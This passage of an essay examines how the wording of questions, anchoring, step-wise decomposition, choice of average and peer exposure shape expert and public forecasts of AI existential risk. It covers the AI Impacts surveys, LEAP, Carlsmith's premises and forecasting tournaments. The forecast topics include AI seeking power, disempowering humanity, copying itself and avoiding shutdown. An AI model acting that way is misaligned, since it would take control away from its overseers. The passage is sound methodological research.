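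Dietterich thought many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would be built, which not every researcher accepts. He thought people could use almost any answer to these questions to support alarming conclusions. He would have preferred a careful analysis of each risk and benefit, and doubted that most respondents had done one. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it because the questions about extinction did not specify how it would happen.

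Asking for a probability suggests that the organisers think the possibility is worth asking about, although it does not presuppose a threat, because respondents can answer 0%. Respondents may take the question as a hint, just as participants in anchoring experiments seem to take the experimenter's number as a hint. Comparing the different wordings in the AI Impacts surveys cannot measure the effect of such a hint, because every version mentioned extinction.

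Dietterich's more specific complaint matters less for the headline result. The three extinction questions did not include that assumption, and their medians were at least as high as the median for the question about long-run effects, which did include it. Van Erven's complaint is also awkward for critics who think the survey exaggerated the risk, because the highest median came from the wording that was closest to naming a mechanism, which was human inability to control AI.

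Katja Grace of AI Impacts told Scientific American that it was important to find out whether most AI researchers thought existential risk was a concern, and that at least one survey should include the question. AI Impacts adds that half of the respondents to the 2023 survey answered questions about everyday dangers, such as misinformation and inequality, before seeing any mention of extinction.

### Who answers and who does not

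Refusals like Dietterich's can bias a survey however its questions are worded. If researchers who find the subject silly or misguided don't answer, the remaining answers will exaggerate concern. Astral Codex Ten suggested that the least speculative researchers might not even have returned the form in earlier surveys. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that she had ignored the invitation because she generally does not reply when strangers email her asking for more work. She suspected that the survey attracted junior people and those keen to make their voices heard, and she criticised it for leaving out the main conferences on AI ethics.

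AI Impacts has replied that about 15% of the people it contacted in 2023 took part, and 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end. Those who saw a question nearly always answered it. Both medians would remain at 5% even if the 5% who dropped out were the least concerned people in the survey and the 5% who skipped the second set of questions about extinction were the least concerned of the rest.

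Dietterich never started the survey, so a count of dropouts would not include him. AI Impacts estimates that about 15% of people who looked at the questions left without answering any. If the 2,778 respondents were the other 85%, about 490 people left. If all of them had answered 0%, the median would have fallen to the answer that is now at about the 41st percentile. The answer at the 45th percentile is 5%, so the new median would probably be 5% or slightly less. Refusals like Dietterich's therefore cannot have distorted the median much, unless they were far more common than this estimate suggests.

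Most of the people invited never looked at the questions, and their views could in principle make a large difference. If the 85% who did not take part would have given a mean of 5% on the general extinction question, the mean for everyone would be 0.15 × 16.2 + 0.85 × 5, or about 6.7%, instead of the reported 16.2%. AI Impacts gives several reasons to doubt that the two groups differ so much. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, and respondents were paid, which gave people with no interest in the subject a reason to take part. In 2022 AI Impacts also tried invitations with different logos, including MIRI's, and with no logo, and got similar response rates, although this was not a careful experiment.

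The known differences between people who answered the survey and those who didn't have effects on the results that partly cancel out. According to AI Impacts, women took part at about two-thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. People who had studied as undergraduates in Asia also took part less often, but they gave higher median probabilities of extinction or disempowerment.

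The best evidence against self-selection comes from respondents who had thought little about the subject. AI Impacts asked respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of machines smarter than humans. Those who answered "a little" or "very little" gave a median probability of extinction or disempowerment of 5%, the same as the median for all respondents. Only 10.3% of all respondents called the subject a particular interest. People worried about extinction may be more willing to take such a survey, but there are too few of them to have produced the median.

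The evidence that the survey did not attract only worried people also suggests that many respondents improvised their answers. People without a settled view are probably easier to influence, so the 5% carries less weight as an expert judgment.

The London survey is no better protected against self-selection. Its organisers emailed 99,516 authors with papers in an online repository and offered no payment. Their reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey, but the 4,260 people whose answers they analysed were 4.3% of those invited. AI Impacts criticises the survey for its low response rate, for not reporting any effort to measure or reduce non-response bias, and for excluding about a fifth of the completed responses. O'Donovan and colleagues accept that their respondents are unlikely to be perfectly representative. People tired of hearing about extinction may have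 been especially keen to tell them about other problems, just as people worried about extinction may have been keen to answer AI Impacts.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In November 2025, a dispute arose over a survey question that offered respondents descriptions to choose from instead of asking for numbers, and that some readers misunderstood. The question came from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute, an experienced survey organisation, had launched in June 2025 to collect repeated forecasts from AI experts, superforecasters and the public. The panel had completed three waves of questions by the time of *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the white paper on its first results. The disputed question was about the pace of AI progress, not existential risk, but similar problems could arise in any survey that asks experts to choose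 among scenarios.

Experts read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030 and estimated what percentage of panelists would then choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. In the slow scenario, AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and make a three-minute song as good as a record label's. Household robots could unload a dishwasher, though more slowly than most people. No scenario described less progress than this. The average expert gave 28% to the slow scenario and 23% to the rapid one.

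Yarrow Bouchard (2025) argued in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* that the survey's slow scenario described "either nearly AGI or AGI outright" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly human abilities in all areas). Calling this much progress "slow" could anchor respondents on fast progress. Bouchard wanted the lowest scenario to describe stagnation or only modest improvement.

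One of the white paper's authors replied that respondents were only meant to choose the scenario that matched their view best, so someone who expected less progress than the slow scenario described could still choose it. Adding more scenarios would have made a long survey longer, and other questions to the panel allowed for a wider range of outcomes. People also disagreed about how much progress the slow scenario required, and some thought AI had already reached it.

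Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a major grant to the institute, defended the question on similar grounds. He added that if the slow scenario had seemed absurdly ambitious to respondents, they would have given it much more than 28%, because anyone who expected less progress had no other option. He later agreed that the question could have been better, perhaps with an option for progress short of all three scenarios, and said he was not ruling out a framing effect.

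Bouchard correctly answered that nobody can measure the effect of a wording from the answers to that wording alone. Respondents would have given the slow scenario a low share if its description made fast progress seem normal, but also if they sincerely expected fast progress. Tereick's 28% is consistent with both explanations. Events up to 2030 may show whether the slow scenario was a sensible minimum, but not whether its wording changed anyone's answer in 2025. To find that out, the institute would have to give a random half of the panel a lower set of scenarios. The white paper's author said that LEAP was already including tests of framing, and that the institute would share more about them later.

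The dispute also revealed that the institute had misreported the answers. It had described the 23% as the probability of rapid progress, but the question asked for a share of the panel's votes. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal showed that the two can differ even for a perfectly rational respondent. For example, an expert might think that rapid progress has a 23% chance, and expect 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it by mistake if it does not. She should then expect an average share of 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%.

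Under the same assumptions, an expert who expects 23% of the votes to go to "rapid" would think rapid progress only about 4% likely, since 0.04 × 90% + 0.96 × 20% is roughly 23%. The assumptions are only illustrative, and no one knows what respondents thought about the panel's judgment. But they show that reporting the expected vote share as a probability could mislead readers by a factor of five, even if the experts were unbiased.

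Many respondents probably did not do this calculation or notice that they were supposed to. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and did not restate the task at the end. titotal reports that one respondent, a superforecaster named David Mathers, admitted misreading it. If others did the same, the average mixes probabilities of rapid progress with predictions of votes, and nobody can now separate them.

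The institute corrected the white paper and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Ezra Karger defended the original design to titotal, arguing that nobody can objectively score a forecast of "rapid progress" because people may still disagree in 2030 about whether it happened, but the institute can count votes and reward accurate predictions. He added that each of the report's five main findings rested on several pieces of evidence, so an error in one question had little effect. titotal accepted both points, but thought the institute should also have asked experts directly for the probability of each scenario.

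## How dividing the risk into steps changes the estimate

Researchers can ask experts directly for the probability of an AI catastrophe, or they can divide the risk into parts, ask about each part and combine the answers. The two methods should give the same result but often don't. Listing the different ways an event could happen tends to raise people's estimates of its probability, while listing the conditions that must all hold and multiplying their probabilities tends to lower the result.

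### Alternatives and conditions

The first of these findings is the basis of support theory, which Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler set out in *Support Theory* (1994). They argued that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves, and that an event seems more likely when its description spells out the possibilities it includes. They discuss an experiment in which Donald Redelmeier and colleagues gave 59 physicians at Stanford University a description of a woman with abdominal pain. Half the physicians estimated the probabilities of two diagnoses and "none of the above". The other half estimated the probabilities of those two diagnoses, three more, and "none of the above". The first group gave "none of the above" 50% on average. The second group gave the three added diagnoses and "none of the above", which together cover the same possibilities, a total of 69%.

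A survey that asks separately about catastrophe from misuse, loss of control and war between AI-equipped states will therefore probably produce a higher total than one that asks about AI catastrophe in general. The higher total is not necessarily worse, since the physicians who saw the short list may have forgotten some diagnoses.

People tend to overestimate the chance that several events will all happen. Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* describes an experiment by Maya Bar-Hillel in which most people preferred to bet on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, rather than once from a bag that was half red. The chance of seven reds is 0.9⁷, or 48%, so most people chose the worse bet. Tversky and Kahneman attributed the mistake to anchoring, because people start from the 90% and adjust too little for the number of draws. If experts do the same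 with a long chain of events, a direct question will produce estimates that are too high, and multiplying the probabilities of the steps will correct them.

### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, contains the best-known estimate of this kind. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at powerful tasks such as scientific research or military strategy, make plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people. Carlsmith divided the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

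| Premise | Probability | Product so far | Final product if this premise alone rises by ten points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 5.9% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 5.8% |
| 3. Safe systems are much harder to build than ones that would seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% | 6.4% |
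| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 5.9% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% | 6.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 5.4% (at 100%) |

The product of the six probabilities is about 5%. Raising any one of them by ten percentage points adds little more than one point at most. Raising all six, with the last stopping at 100%, gives 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.5 × 1, or 12.7%. Lowering all six by ten points gives 1.6%. Few people could say whether their probability for a premise like the third is 40% or 50%, yet estimating every premise ten points too high gives a total almost eight times as large as estimating every premise ten points too low.

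Carlsmith acknowledged this instability. When he used low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he said his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he was thinking about. In May 2022 he raised that estimate to more than 10%. The note announcing the change gave no new probabilities for the premises, but the calculation above shows that the increase didn't require a dramatic change in his views.

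He also tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again came to about 5%. This is a weak test of whether the number of steps matters, because he had already worked through the longer version and was trying to make his answers consistent. He himself doubted that the exercise did much to remove bias.

### What other people gave for the same premises

Open Philanthropy invited other people to review the report, and twelve of the reviews are public. Reviewers were instructed to read the report before answering (Aschenbrenner, 2021, *Alignment report reviewer questions*), so Carlsmith's figures could have anchored theirs. Their totals still ranged from 0.00002%, or 1 in 5 million, to more than 77%, with a median just under 3%.

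In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment published a group of superforecasters' answers on the same premises. The table compares their median answers with those of Carlsmith and two of the reviewers, the philosopher David Thorstad and the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo.

| | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Kokotajlo | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Possible and affordable | 65% | 80% | 77% | 75% |
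| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% | 90% | 20% |
| 3. Safe systems much harder | 40% | 58% | 75% | 0.1% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 90% | 30% |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 95% | 0.5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 98% | 98% |
| Product of the six | 5.1% | 0.2% | 44% | 0.00002% |
| Overall estimate given | 5% | 1% | 65% | 0.00002% |

Dividing the risk into steps shows where people disagree, which a single figure would hide. The superforecasters' estimate for the first three premises combined was twice Carlsmith's (42% against 21%), but their estimate for the last three was about one-fiftieth of his (0.5% against 25%). They expected dangerous systems to be tempting to build, but thought people would probably stop the systems before they took over. Whether the loss of human control would be a catastrophe depends largely on what one values, so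 part of the gap on the last three premises is not a disagreement about forecasts.

The superforecasters' overall estimate of 1% was about five times the product of their median estimates for each step. Dividing the question seems to have caused this gap, but the gap could also arise if every forecaster's overall estimate equalled the product of their own steps. Suppose three people estimate two steps. One gives 10% and 90%, another 90% and 10%, and the third 10% for both. Their products are 9%, 9% and 1%, so the median product is 9%, but the median for each step is 10%, and multiplying those medians gives 1%. Some superforecasters may also have calculated their overall estimate from the steps, in which case it was not a separate judgment.

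Good Judgment also asked questions that did not use the six premises. The superforecasters gave a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070 and, if it arrived by then, a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AI by 2200. Multiplying these gives 2.4%, twelve times the product of the six medians. The later date could explain some of this difference, since it allows another 130 years for a catastrophe to happen.

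Most reviewers' overall estimates matched the product of their steps to within rounding, so they probably got them by multiplying. Kokotajlo is the clearest exception. His six answers multiply to 44%, but he put the total at 65%. He, Eli Lifland and Nate Soares of MIRI worried that dividing the risk this way would make estimates too low. Soares merged most of the steps. He gave 85% for the first premise, 95% for the difficulty of building safe systems, and 95% for catastrophe if both were true, which multiply to 77%.

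### Whether the steps make the answer too low

Critics call the supposed bias the multiple-stage fallacy. Carlsmith himself listed three ways it could arise. When judging a later premise, people may fail to properly imagine that the earlier ones have come true, and they may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability. The conclusion may also be true even if one of the premises is false.

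titotal illustrates the first problem with a political forecast. In 2015 Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of the Republican nomination. He had divided the contest into six stages and given Trump a 50% chance of surviving each, which comes to 1.6%. Silver later accepted that this was far too low. The likeliest mistake was to treat the stages as separate hurdles, when a candidate who survives the early ones has shown that he is stronger than expected. If the chance had been 50% at the first stage and 80% at each of the other five, the total would have been 16%.

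To judge the fifth premise of Carlsmith's argument, people have to imagine a world in which companies have deployed unsafe AI systems, any earlier warnings have failed to stop them, and the systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage. Someone who pictures today's world and adds a large accident will probably be too confident that the authorities would regain control. The superforecasters gave this step only 5%. If they had given it 24%, the product of their medians would have matched their overall estimate. But 5% may have been their considered view, since a trillion dollars of damage, which Carlsmith reckons is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still far short of the defeat of humanity.

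Reluctance to give high probabilities can lower the final estimate. A person who is 99% sure of each of six steps should give the whole chain 94%. If she never writes more than 90% for anything, her answers multiply to 53%, and with twelve steps they would multiply to 28%. Reluctance to give very low probabilities can raise the estimate. A sceptic who thinks one step has a 0.1% chance, but writes 5% because anything lower would feel arrogant, makes the final product 50 times too high. Avoiding extreme values therefore lowers the estimates of people who expect a catastrophe and raises those of people who think some step is nearly impossible, which would make the two camps look closer together than they are.

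Thorstad gave some extreme probabilities, and some readers found his answers absurd. In the LessWrong discussion *reviews of is power seeking ai an existential risk*, one commenter laughed at his total, while another replied that very high or very low probabilities are not wrong in principle. Another suggestion was that people should hesitate more over very low values in a chain than over very high ones. The arithmetic supports this as a practical rule, because a mistake at the low end changes the product far more. Changing one step from 99% to 99.9% raises the product by less than 1%, but changing one from 1% to 0.1% divides it by ten.

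Carlsmith agreed that his premises do not cover every route to catastrophe. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases. The product is therefore a lower bound, though apparently a close one, since he also said he would feel far less worried if any premise turned out to be false.

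Soares's deeper objection was that survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right. If avoiding catastrophe required success at six separate tasks, each with an 80% chance, humanity would have a 26% chance of survival and a 74% chance of catastrophe, even though each task would probably succeed. Carlsmith restated his argument in terms of survival and got 95%, but this doesn't answer Soares, because he reversed each premise so that humanity would survive if any one of the original premises was false. They disagree about which outcome is the default, and neither way of multiplying the probabilities can settle that.

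### Whether a single question makes it too high

Carlsmith defended his method with the opposite complaint, that compressing an argument into a few premises, or forecasting only the conclusion, can hide how many conditions must be met. titotal also thinks it reasonable to divide a forecast into steps, despite Silver's mistake. Presidential campaigns are hard to survive, and a forecaster who ignored the stages would have overestimated the chances of earlier outsiders such as Herman Cain, who led some polls and then faded.

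Bar-Hillel's marble experiment is the best evidence for this complaint, because the correct answer is known and people overestimated the probability of the whole chain. However, her participants knew the probability of each draw, and the draws were independent. AI experts have to guess each probability, and the steps are closely linked, so multiplying can introduce new errors. The known biases can raise or lower an estimate, and nobody has measured their sizes for this question. A direct estimate and a product that differ by a factor of five, as the superforecasters' did, may therefore be about equally credible. Randomly assigning experts to give one or the other would help, but this doesn't seem to have been done with Carlsmith's premises.

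### How the choice of average changes the result

Once people have estimated every step, someone still has to combine their answers. In *Dissolving AI Risk* (2022), Bates argued that the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI was about 1.6%, far below what most people in the field believed. The figure came from a survey of 42 readers of three online forums, who estimated the probabilities of a version of Carlsmith's later premises, assuming that advanced AI would exist. Bates picked one person's answer at random for each step, multiplied the answers together, and repeated this 5,000 times. More than half of the products were below 3%, while about one in twenty was 50% or higher.

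To summarise these products, Bates used the geometric mean of odds. This means converting each probability to odds, multiplying all the odds together, taking the root that corresponds to the number of estimates, and converting the result back to a probability. It gives much more weight to very small numbers than a simple mean does. The same 42 people's answers support four quite different headlines:

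| | Simple mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's own answers multiplied | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Answers mixed at random between people | 9.6% | 1.6% |

Bates attributed the low result to the way uncertain steps combine. One very low answer makes the whole product small, and no high answer can offset it, because even 100% leaves the product unchanged. This explains why so many of the products were small, but the simple mean of those same products is still 9.6%. Mixing the answers reduced the estimate by less than half, whereas changing the type of average reduced it by a factor of six or more. Most of the difference between 17.3% and 1.6% therefore comes from the choice of average.

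Mixing people's answers at random is also open to question, because people who are optimistic about one step are often optimistic about the next for the same underlying reason, and mixing removes this connection. Suppose one person gives 10% for each of six steps, for a total of one in a million, and another gives 99% for each, for a total of 94%. If one of them is right and we cannot tell which, the probability of catastrophe is the simple mean, 47%. If we instead mix their answers at random, we assume that the optimist may be right about some steps and the pessimist about others, and the simple mean of the products falls to 2.6%. Bates found some correlation between the survey's answers but judged it too weak to overturn the conclusion.

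The right average depends on why people's estimates differ. If a fair coin toss decides between using a machine that fails 1% of the time and one that fails 50% of the time, the chance of failure is the simple mean, 25.5%. Someone who accepted bets on failure at odds based on the geometric mean, 9%, would lose money on average. If the 42 people hold rival theories of AI, only one of which can be true, their answers are like the two machines' failure rates, which favors the simple mean. If they are all making noisy guesses from much the same evidence, the geometric mean is easier to defend, and its supporters cite two large evaluations of pooled forecasts in which it outperformed the simple mean.

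In the reviews of Carlsmith's report, the combined estimate depends heavily on one or two people. With the two open-ended answers set at their limits, the twelve overall estimates have a simple mean of about 17% and a geometric mean of odds of about 1.3%. Removing Thorstad's estimate raises the geometric mean to 3.4% but barely changes the simple mean. The simple mean depends just as heavily on the highest estimates, since Kokotajlo's and Soares's together account for 70% of it.

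## What happens when forecasters see one another's estimates

Averaging experts' estimates works best when their errors are independent, but AI experts read one another's figures, argue about them and sometimes revise their own. In the best-known trial in which a group exchanged estimates for months, participants barely changed theirs. The estimates should have converged if other people's numbers influenced participants as strongly as anchors do in the laboratory.

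### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI or other threats to humanity. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, describes a four-stage process in which participants worked in teams to refine their forecasts and their reasons. Each team also summarised its members' main arguments. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the organisers hoped that combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill would produce a consensus.

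The institute could not pay forecasters in 2022 for being right about 2100, so it gave prizes for well-argued written reasons. For questions that looked beyond 2030, it also used reciprocal scoring, in which participants gave their own forecasts and then predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. The closest predictions got the best scores. Participants therefore had a financial reason both to learn other people's forecasts and to change them.

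The table gives the final medians for AI. "Catastrophe" means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" includes the population falling below 5,000.

| Event caused by AI | AI experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.35% | 0.01% | 35 |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 5% | 0.73% | 7 |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 12% | 2.13% | 6 |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.02% | 0.0001% | 200 |
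| Extinction by 2050 | 1.1% | 0.03% | 37 |
| Extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |

*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger 2023), the original report on the tournament, found "minimal convergence of beliefs" and said disagreement was largest about AI. Karger and colleagues later wrote that neither side had materially changed the other's views. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, few of even the most active participants changed their minds.

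Small changes in these medians would mean little, because only 29 AI experts answered the question about extinction. A survey after the tournament reached 21 of them. The median of those 21 experts' original tournament forecasts for 2100 was 2%, compared with 3% for all 29, so leaving out eight people lowered the median by a third even though no one had changed their forecast.

### The estimates that came with the question

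The documentation for the questions on AI risk listed earlier forecasts and expert surveys. A commenter on Hadshar's post found seven figures in the list: 5%, 1 in 10, 5%, 5%, "0 to 10%", 0.05% and 5%. They included Ord's estimate of 1 in 10 and one by Carlsmith. Participants could have read the list before making their first forecasts, since it came with the question. If it influenced those first forecasts, the stability of later ones would not reveal it.

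The reader pointed out that four of the seven figures were identical and that the experts' median ended up close to them. On this view, the experts were unconsciously afraid to stray far from 5%, while the superforecasters were better at resisting anchors and noticed that most of the estimates came from one community.

Both groups had the same list, so it can explain the gap between them only if experts are more susceptible to anchors than superforecasters, and nobody has tested that. The list may also have raised the superforecasters' median for 2100, even though that median is only about one-thirteenth of 5%. There was no comparison group without the list.

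One participant, who had put the risk of extinction at 22%, thought many people had treated Ord's and Carlsmith's estimates as the "doomer" position and had not wanted to sound even crazier. This would be fear of looking extreme more than anchoring in the usual sense, and it would lower high estimates without raising low ones. It did not deter this participant, whose estimate was more than twice Ord's.

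Another participant had a simpler explanation, which was that the people in the tournament resembled those who had answered the earlier surveys, so similar answers were to be expected. This participant also noticed some deference to the literature and to group averages, and recalled that about one in eight members of the group had used Carlsmith's steps with their own probabilities. Because those members had borrowed his method, their estimates could have come out close to his even if they had ignored his total.

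The table allows a rough test of whether the list drew the two groups' estimates together. Ord's estimate covers the next hundred years and Carlsmith's the period to 2070, so any effect should be stronger for 2100 than for 2030. The groups differ by a factor of only 8 for extinction by 2100, compared with 200 for 2030. But the gap would also be smaller for 2100 if both groups expected powerful AI eventually and disagreed about how soon, or if they were imprecise with tiny probabilities in their answers for 2030.

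### Fading effort

Many participants may have barely engaged with one another's estimates. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement cited dropout rates of 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts, and suggested that a long forecasting tournament was a much more unusual commitment for experts than for superforecasters.

One participant lost motivation as everything took longer than expected. The first forecast, about pandemics, took about 90 minutes. Feedback from teammates often took more than a week to arrive, by which time the participant had forgotten the question and had to rely on notes. Other people's notes seemed hastily written and took effort to read. The team was a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, and the participant thought three to five people would have worked better.

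The complaints quoted in the comments on Hadshar's post are harsher. One person reported that only about a third of the group had joined the discussion. Another had seen people give an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, which is logically impossible. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, wrote that the persuasion stages lasted nearly three months but had sharply diminishing returns after a couple of weeks. He would have preferred to concentrate on a few central disagreements, such as when AI would become dangerous. But another participant thought most of the best exchanges came in the later stages.

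Fatigue weakens any conclusion about anchoring, because participants who didn't read the other side's estimates cannot have resisted their influence. However, it does not explain why the most active participants also kept their original estimates.

### Resisting other people's numbers or keeping one's own

Suppose an AI expert estimates existential risk at 3%, reads a superforecaster's case for 0.3%, and stays at 3%. She may have considered the lower estimate and found no good reason to move toward it. Or she may have anchored on her own estimate because she had already written it down and defended it to her team. Her final answer is the same either way, but only the first explanation reflects well on her expertise.

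Forecasters may have been reasonable to keep their estimates. McCluskey saw little evidence that either group knew much about AI risk that he did not already know, and he suspected that most of the revisions were "the blind leading the blind". He used the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl to persuade one person that AI might come to understand causality. But that person probably had several similar doubts that never came up, so giving up one of them would not have required a large revision.

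Some evidence suggests that participants were holding on to their own numbers. Karger and colleagues argue that the lack of movement would be puzzling if participants had been weighing the evidence methodically, but less so if they were looking for evidence that confirmed their views, on questions where they were unlikely to be proved embarrassingly wrong soon. In support, they report that the strongest proponents of AI risk overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be. These participants may have guessed others' answers by starting from their own and adjusting too little. But they could also have spent their time among colleagues with high estimates and taken those estimates as typical.

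A commenter on Hadshar's post quoted Astral Codex Ten as reporting that the institute went back to a few of the forecasters in May 2023, after GPT-4's release, to ask whether they wanted to change their forecasts. They mostly didn't, though the report gives no numbers. At least some of them probably learned something new from GPT-4, but they could have accepted that AI was improving faster than expected without thinking extinction more likely.

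On balance, the tournament's results slightly favor the idea that people stick to their own first number over the idea that expertise protects them from being swayed by new ones. The tournament was not designed to separate these explanations, which would require giving randomly chosen participants a high or low estimate from a colleague, some before their first forecast and others after it. If the estimate moved only the people who had not yet made a forecast, commitment would be the likely reason the others did not move, since both groups would have the same expertise.

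### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned experts

The institute ran a smaller project in April and May 2023 that removed some of these problems, as Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It brought together 11 people sceptical of AI risk and 11 concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts. The concerned participants were all experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, or by others in the effective altruism community. For eight weeks, both groups read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls.

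The main question was how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The project defined this as human extinction or a collapse that keeps the world's population below 1 million or its economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median hours spent | 80 | 31 |
| Median estimate at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median estimate at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
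| Share of the gap crossed, by subtraction | 0.1% | 20% |
| Share of the gap crossed, in orders of magnitude | 3% | 4% |

The concerned group seems to have made nearly all of the movement in percentage points, but the two groups moved by about the same small amount in orders of magnitude. The concerned group's estimate went from 250 times the other group's to about 170 times. Anchors moved the estimates of estate agents and car experts much more than this in the earlier experiments, but those experts had not given their own estimates before they saw the anchor.

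Even the small movement may have had little to do with the other side's numbers. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of the six attributed the change to the new attention AI risk was getting from policymakers and the public after GPT-4. These three would probably have learned of that attention anyway.

Lack of effort is a poor explanation for the groups' disagreement. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, both during the project and in later surveys. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he saw no evidence that people would have agreed if they had spent 1,000 hours instead of 50 to 100.

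The participants also said what would change their minds. One question was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find before 2030 that a system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave this about a 1% chance. Karger said such a finding would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to about 1%, a far larger change than eight weeks of discussion with the other side had produced. This suggests that a demonstration could persuade the sceptics more than opinions and theoretical arguments had, although people are not always good at predicting how they will react to evidence.

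For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their estimates by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is more likely to reflect trust than conformity. Participants may assume that peers whose reasoning they respect would change their minds only after learning something surprising, though participants who think this way could still defer too much. The same people who ignored the other camp's numbers for eight weeks expected to pay attention to numbers from their own. A test that shows experts only the estimates of people they disagree with could therefore make them look more resistant than they are.

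The sceptics did not give low probabilities to everything. They gave a median probability of 30% to a broader set of bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, which included extinction, the loss of half the population and a large fall in well-being. The concerned group gave 40%. Both groups also thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. But the sceptics' median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the concerned group's was 2045. This gap looks like a real disagreement about the world, because anchoring on a percentage could not plausibly produce a difference of four centuries.

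### An expert figure shown to the public

Members of the public have less reason than these forecasters to defend a first estimate. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* describes four informal polls of about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main poll. Participants estimated the probability that very advanced AI, if developed, would cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment. They then read one of eleven arguments, said how compelling they found it, and estimated the probability again.

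One argument was a control, which claimed only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. People found it more compelling than most of the others, although it did little to raise their estimates. In the main poll, 65% of participants gave the same probability before and after reading, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it. With the control excluded, the average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points. In the first poll, which listed counterarguments below each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates and 7 raised them.

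The argument from expert opinion was the least effective at raising estimates. According to a comment on the post, it told people that experts put "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)" on human extinction. The commenter suggested that estimates fell after this argument because people first give a higher probability than they really believe, then move towards the experts' number. Across the polls, the average estimate before any argument was 24% and the median was 11%, so 5% was lower than most people's initial estimates.

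Someone who lowers her estimate from 20% to 12% after reading that experts say 5% may be anchoring on their figure, but she may also be deferring sensibly. She has probably never studied the subject, and she would need unusual confidence to ignore a much lower estimate from people who have. The writer who cited the 5% meant it to sound alarming, but a reader who had expected a higher figure could reasonably find it reassuring.

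The experts' 5% was for extinction, while the poll also asked about substantial disempowerment. This difference should limit how much a careful reader revises her own answer. If she thought disempowerment much more likely than extinction, she could accept the experts' figure in full and still keep her answer unchanged.

AI Impacts could separate anchoring from deference by showing respondents the same number from different sources before they answer again. One group would read that experts say 5%, and another would see a 5 that they knew was drawn at random. If the random number had no effect, deference would better explain the first group's revisions. A third group could read that experts say 30%, to check that the number matters and not just the mention of experts.

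The result may also be noise. With 500 people and eleven arguments, each argument had only about 45 readers in the main poll, and perhaps 16 of them changed their answer. One of the eleven also had to come last. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 for persuasiveness and then lowered their estimate from 26% to 0%. AI Impacts calls the poll "small and scrappy" and did no careful analysis.

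The effect of the answer format is somewhat better evidence of influence. Some people typed a number, some used a slider, and others chose from buttons marked with ranges. Those with buttons gave substantially lower estimates before they had read anything. Nathan Young, who worked on the polls, thought the buttons for "less than 1%" and "1–5%" had made low answers more noticeable and more socially acceptable. Bensinger made a similar complaint about the menu in the 2020 survey of AI risk specialists. The poll result makes his explanation more plausible, although the specialists had thought about the question before and most of the public had not.

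### Ratings over three rounds

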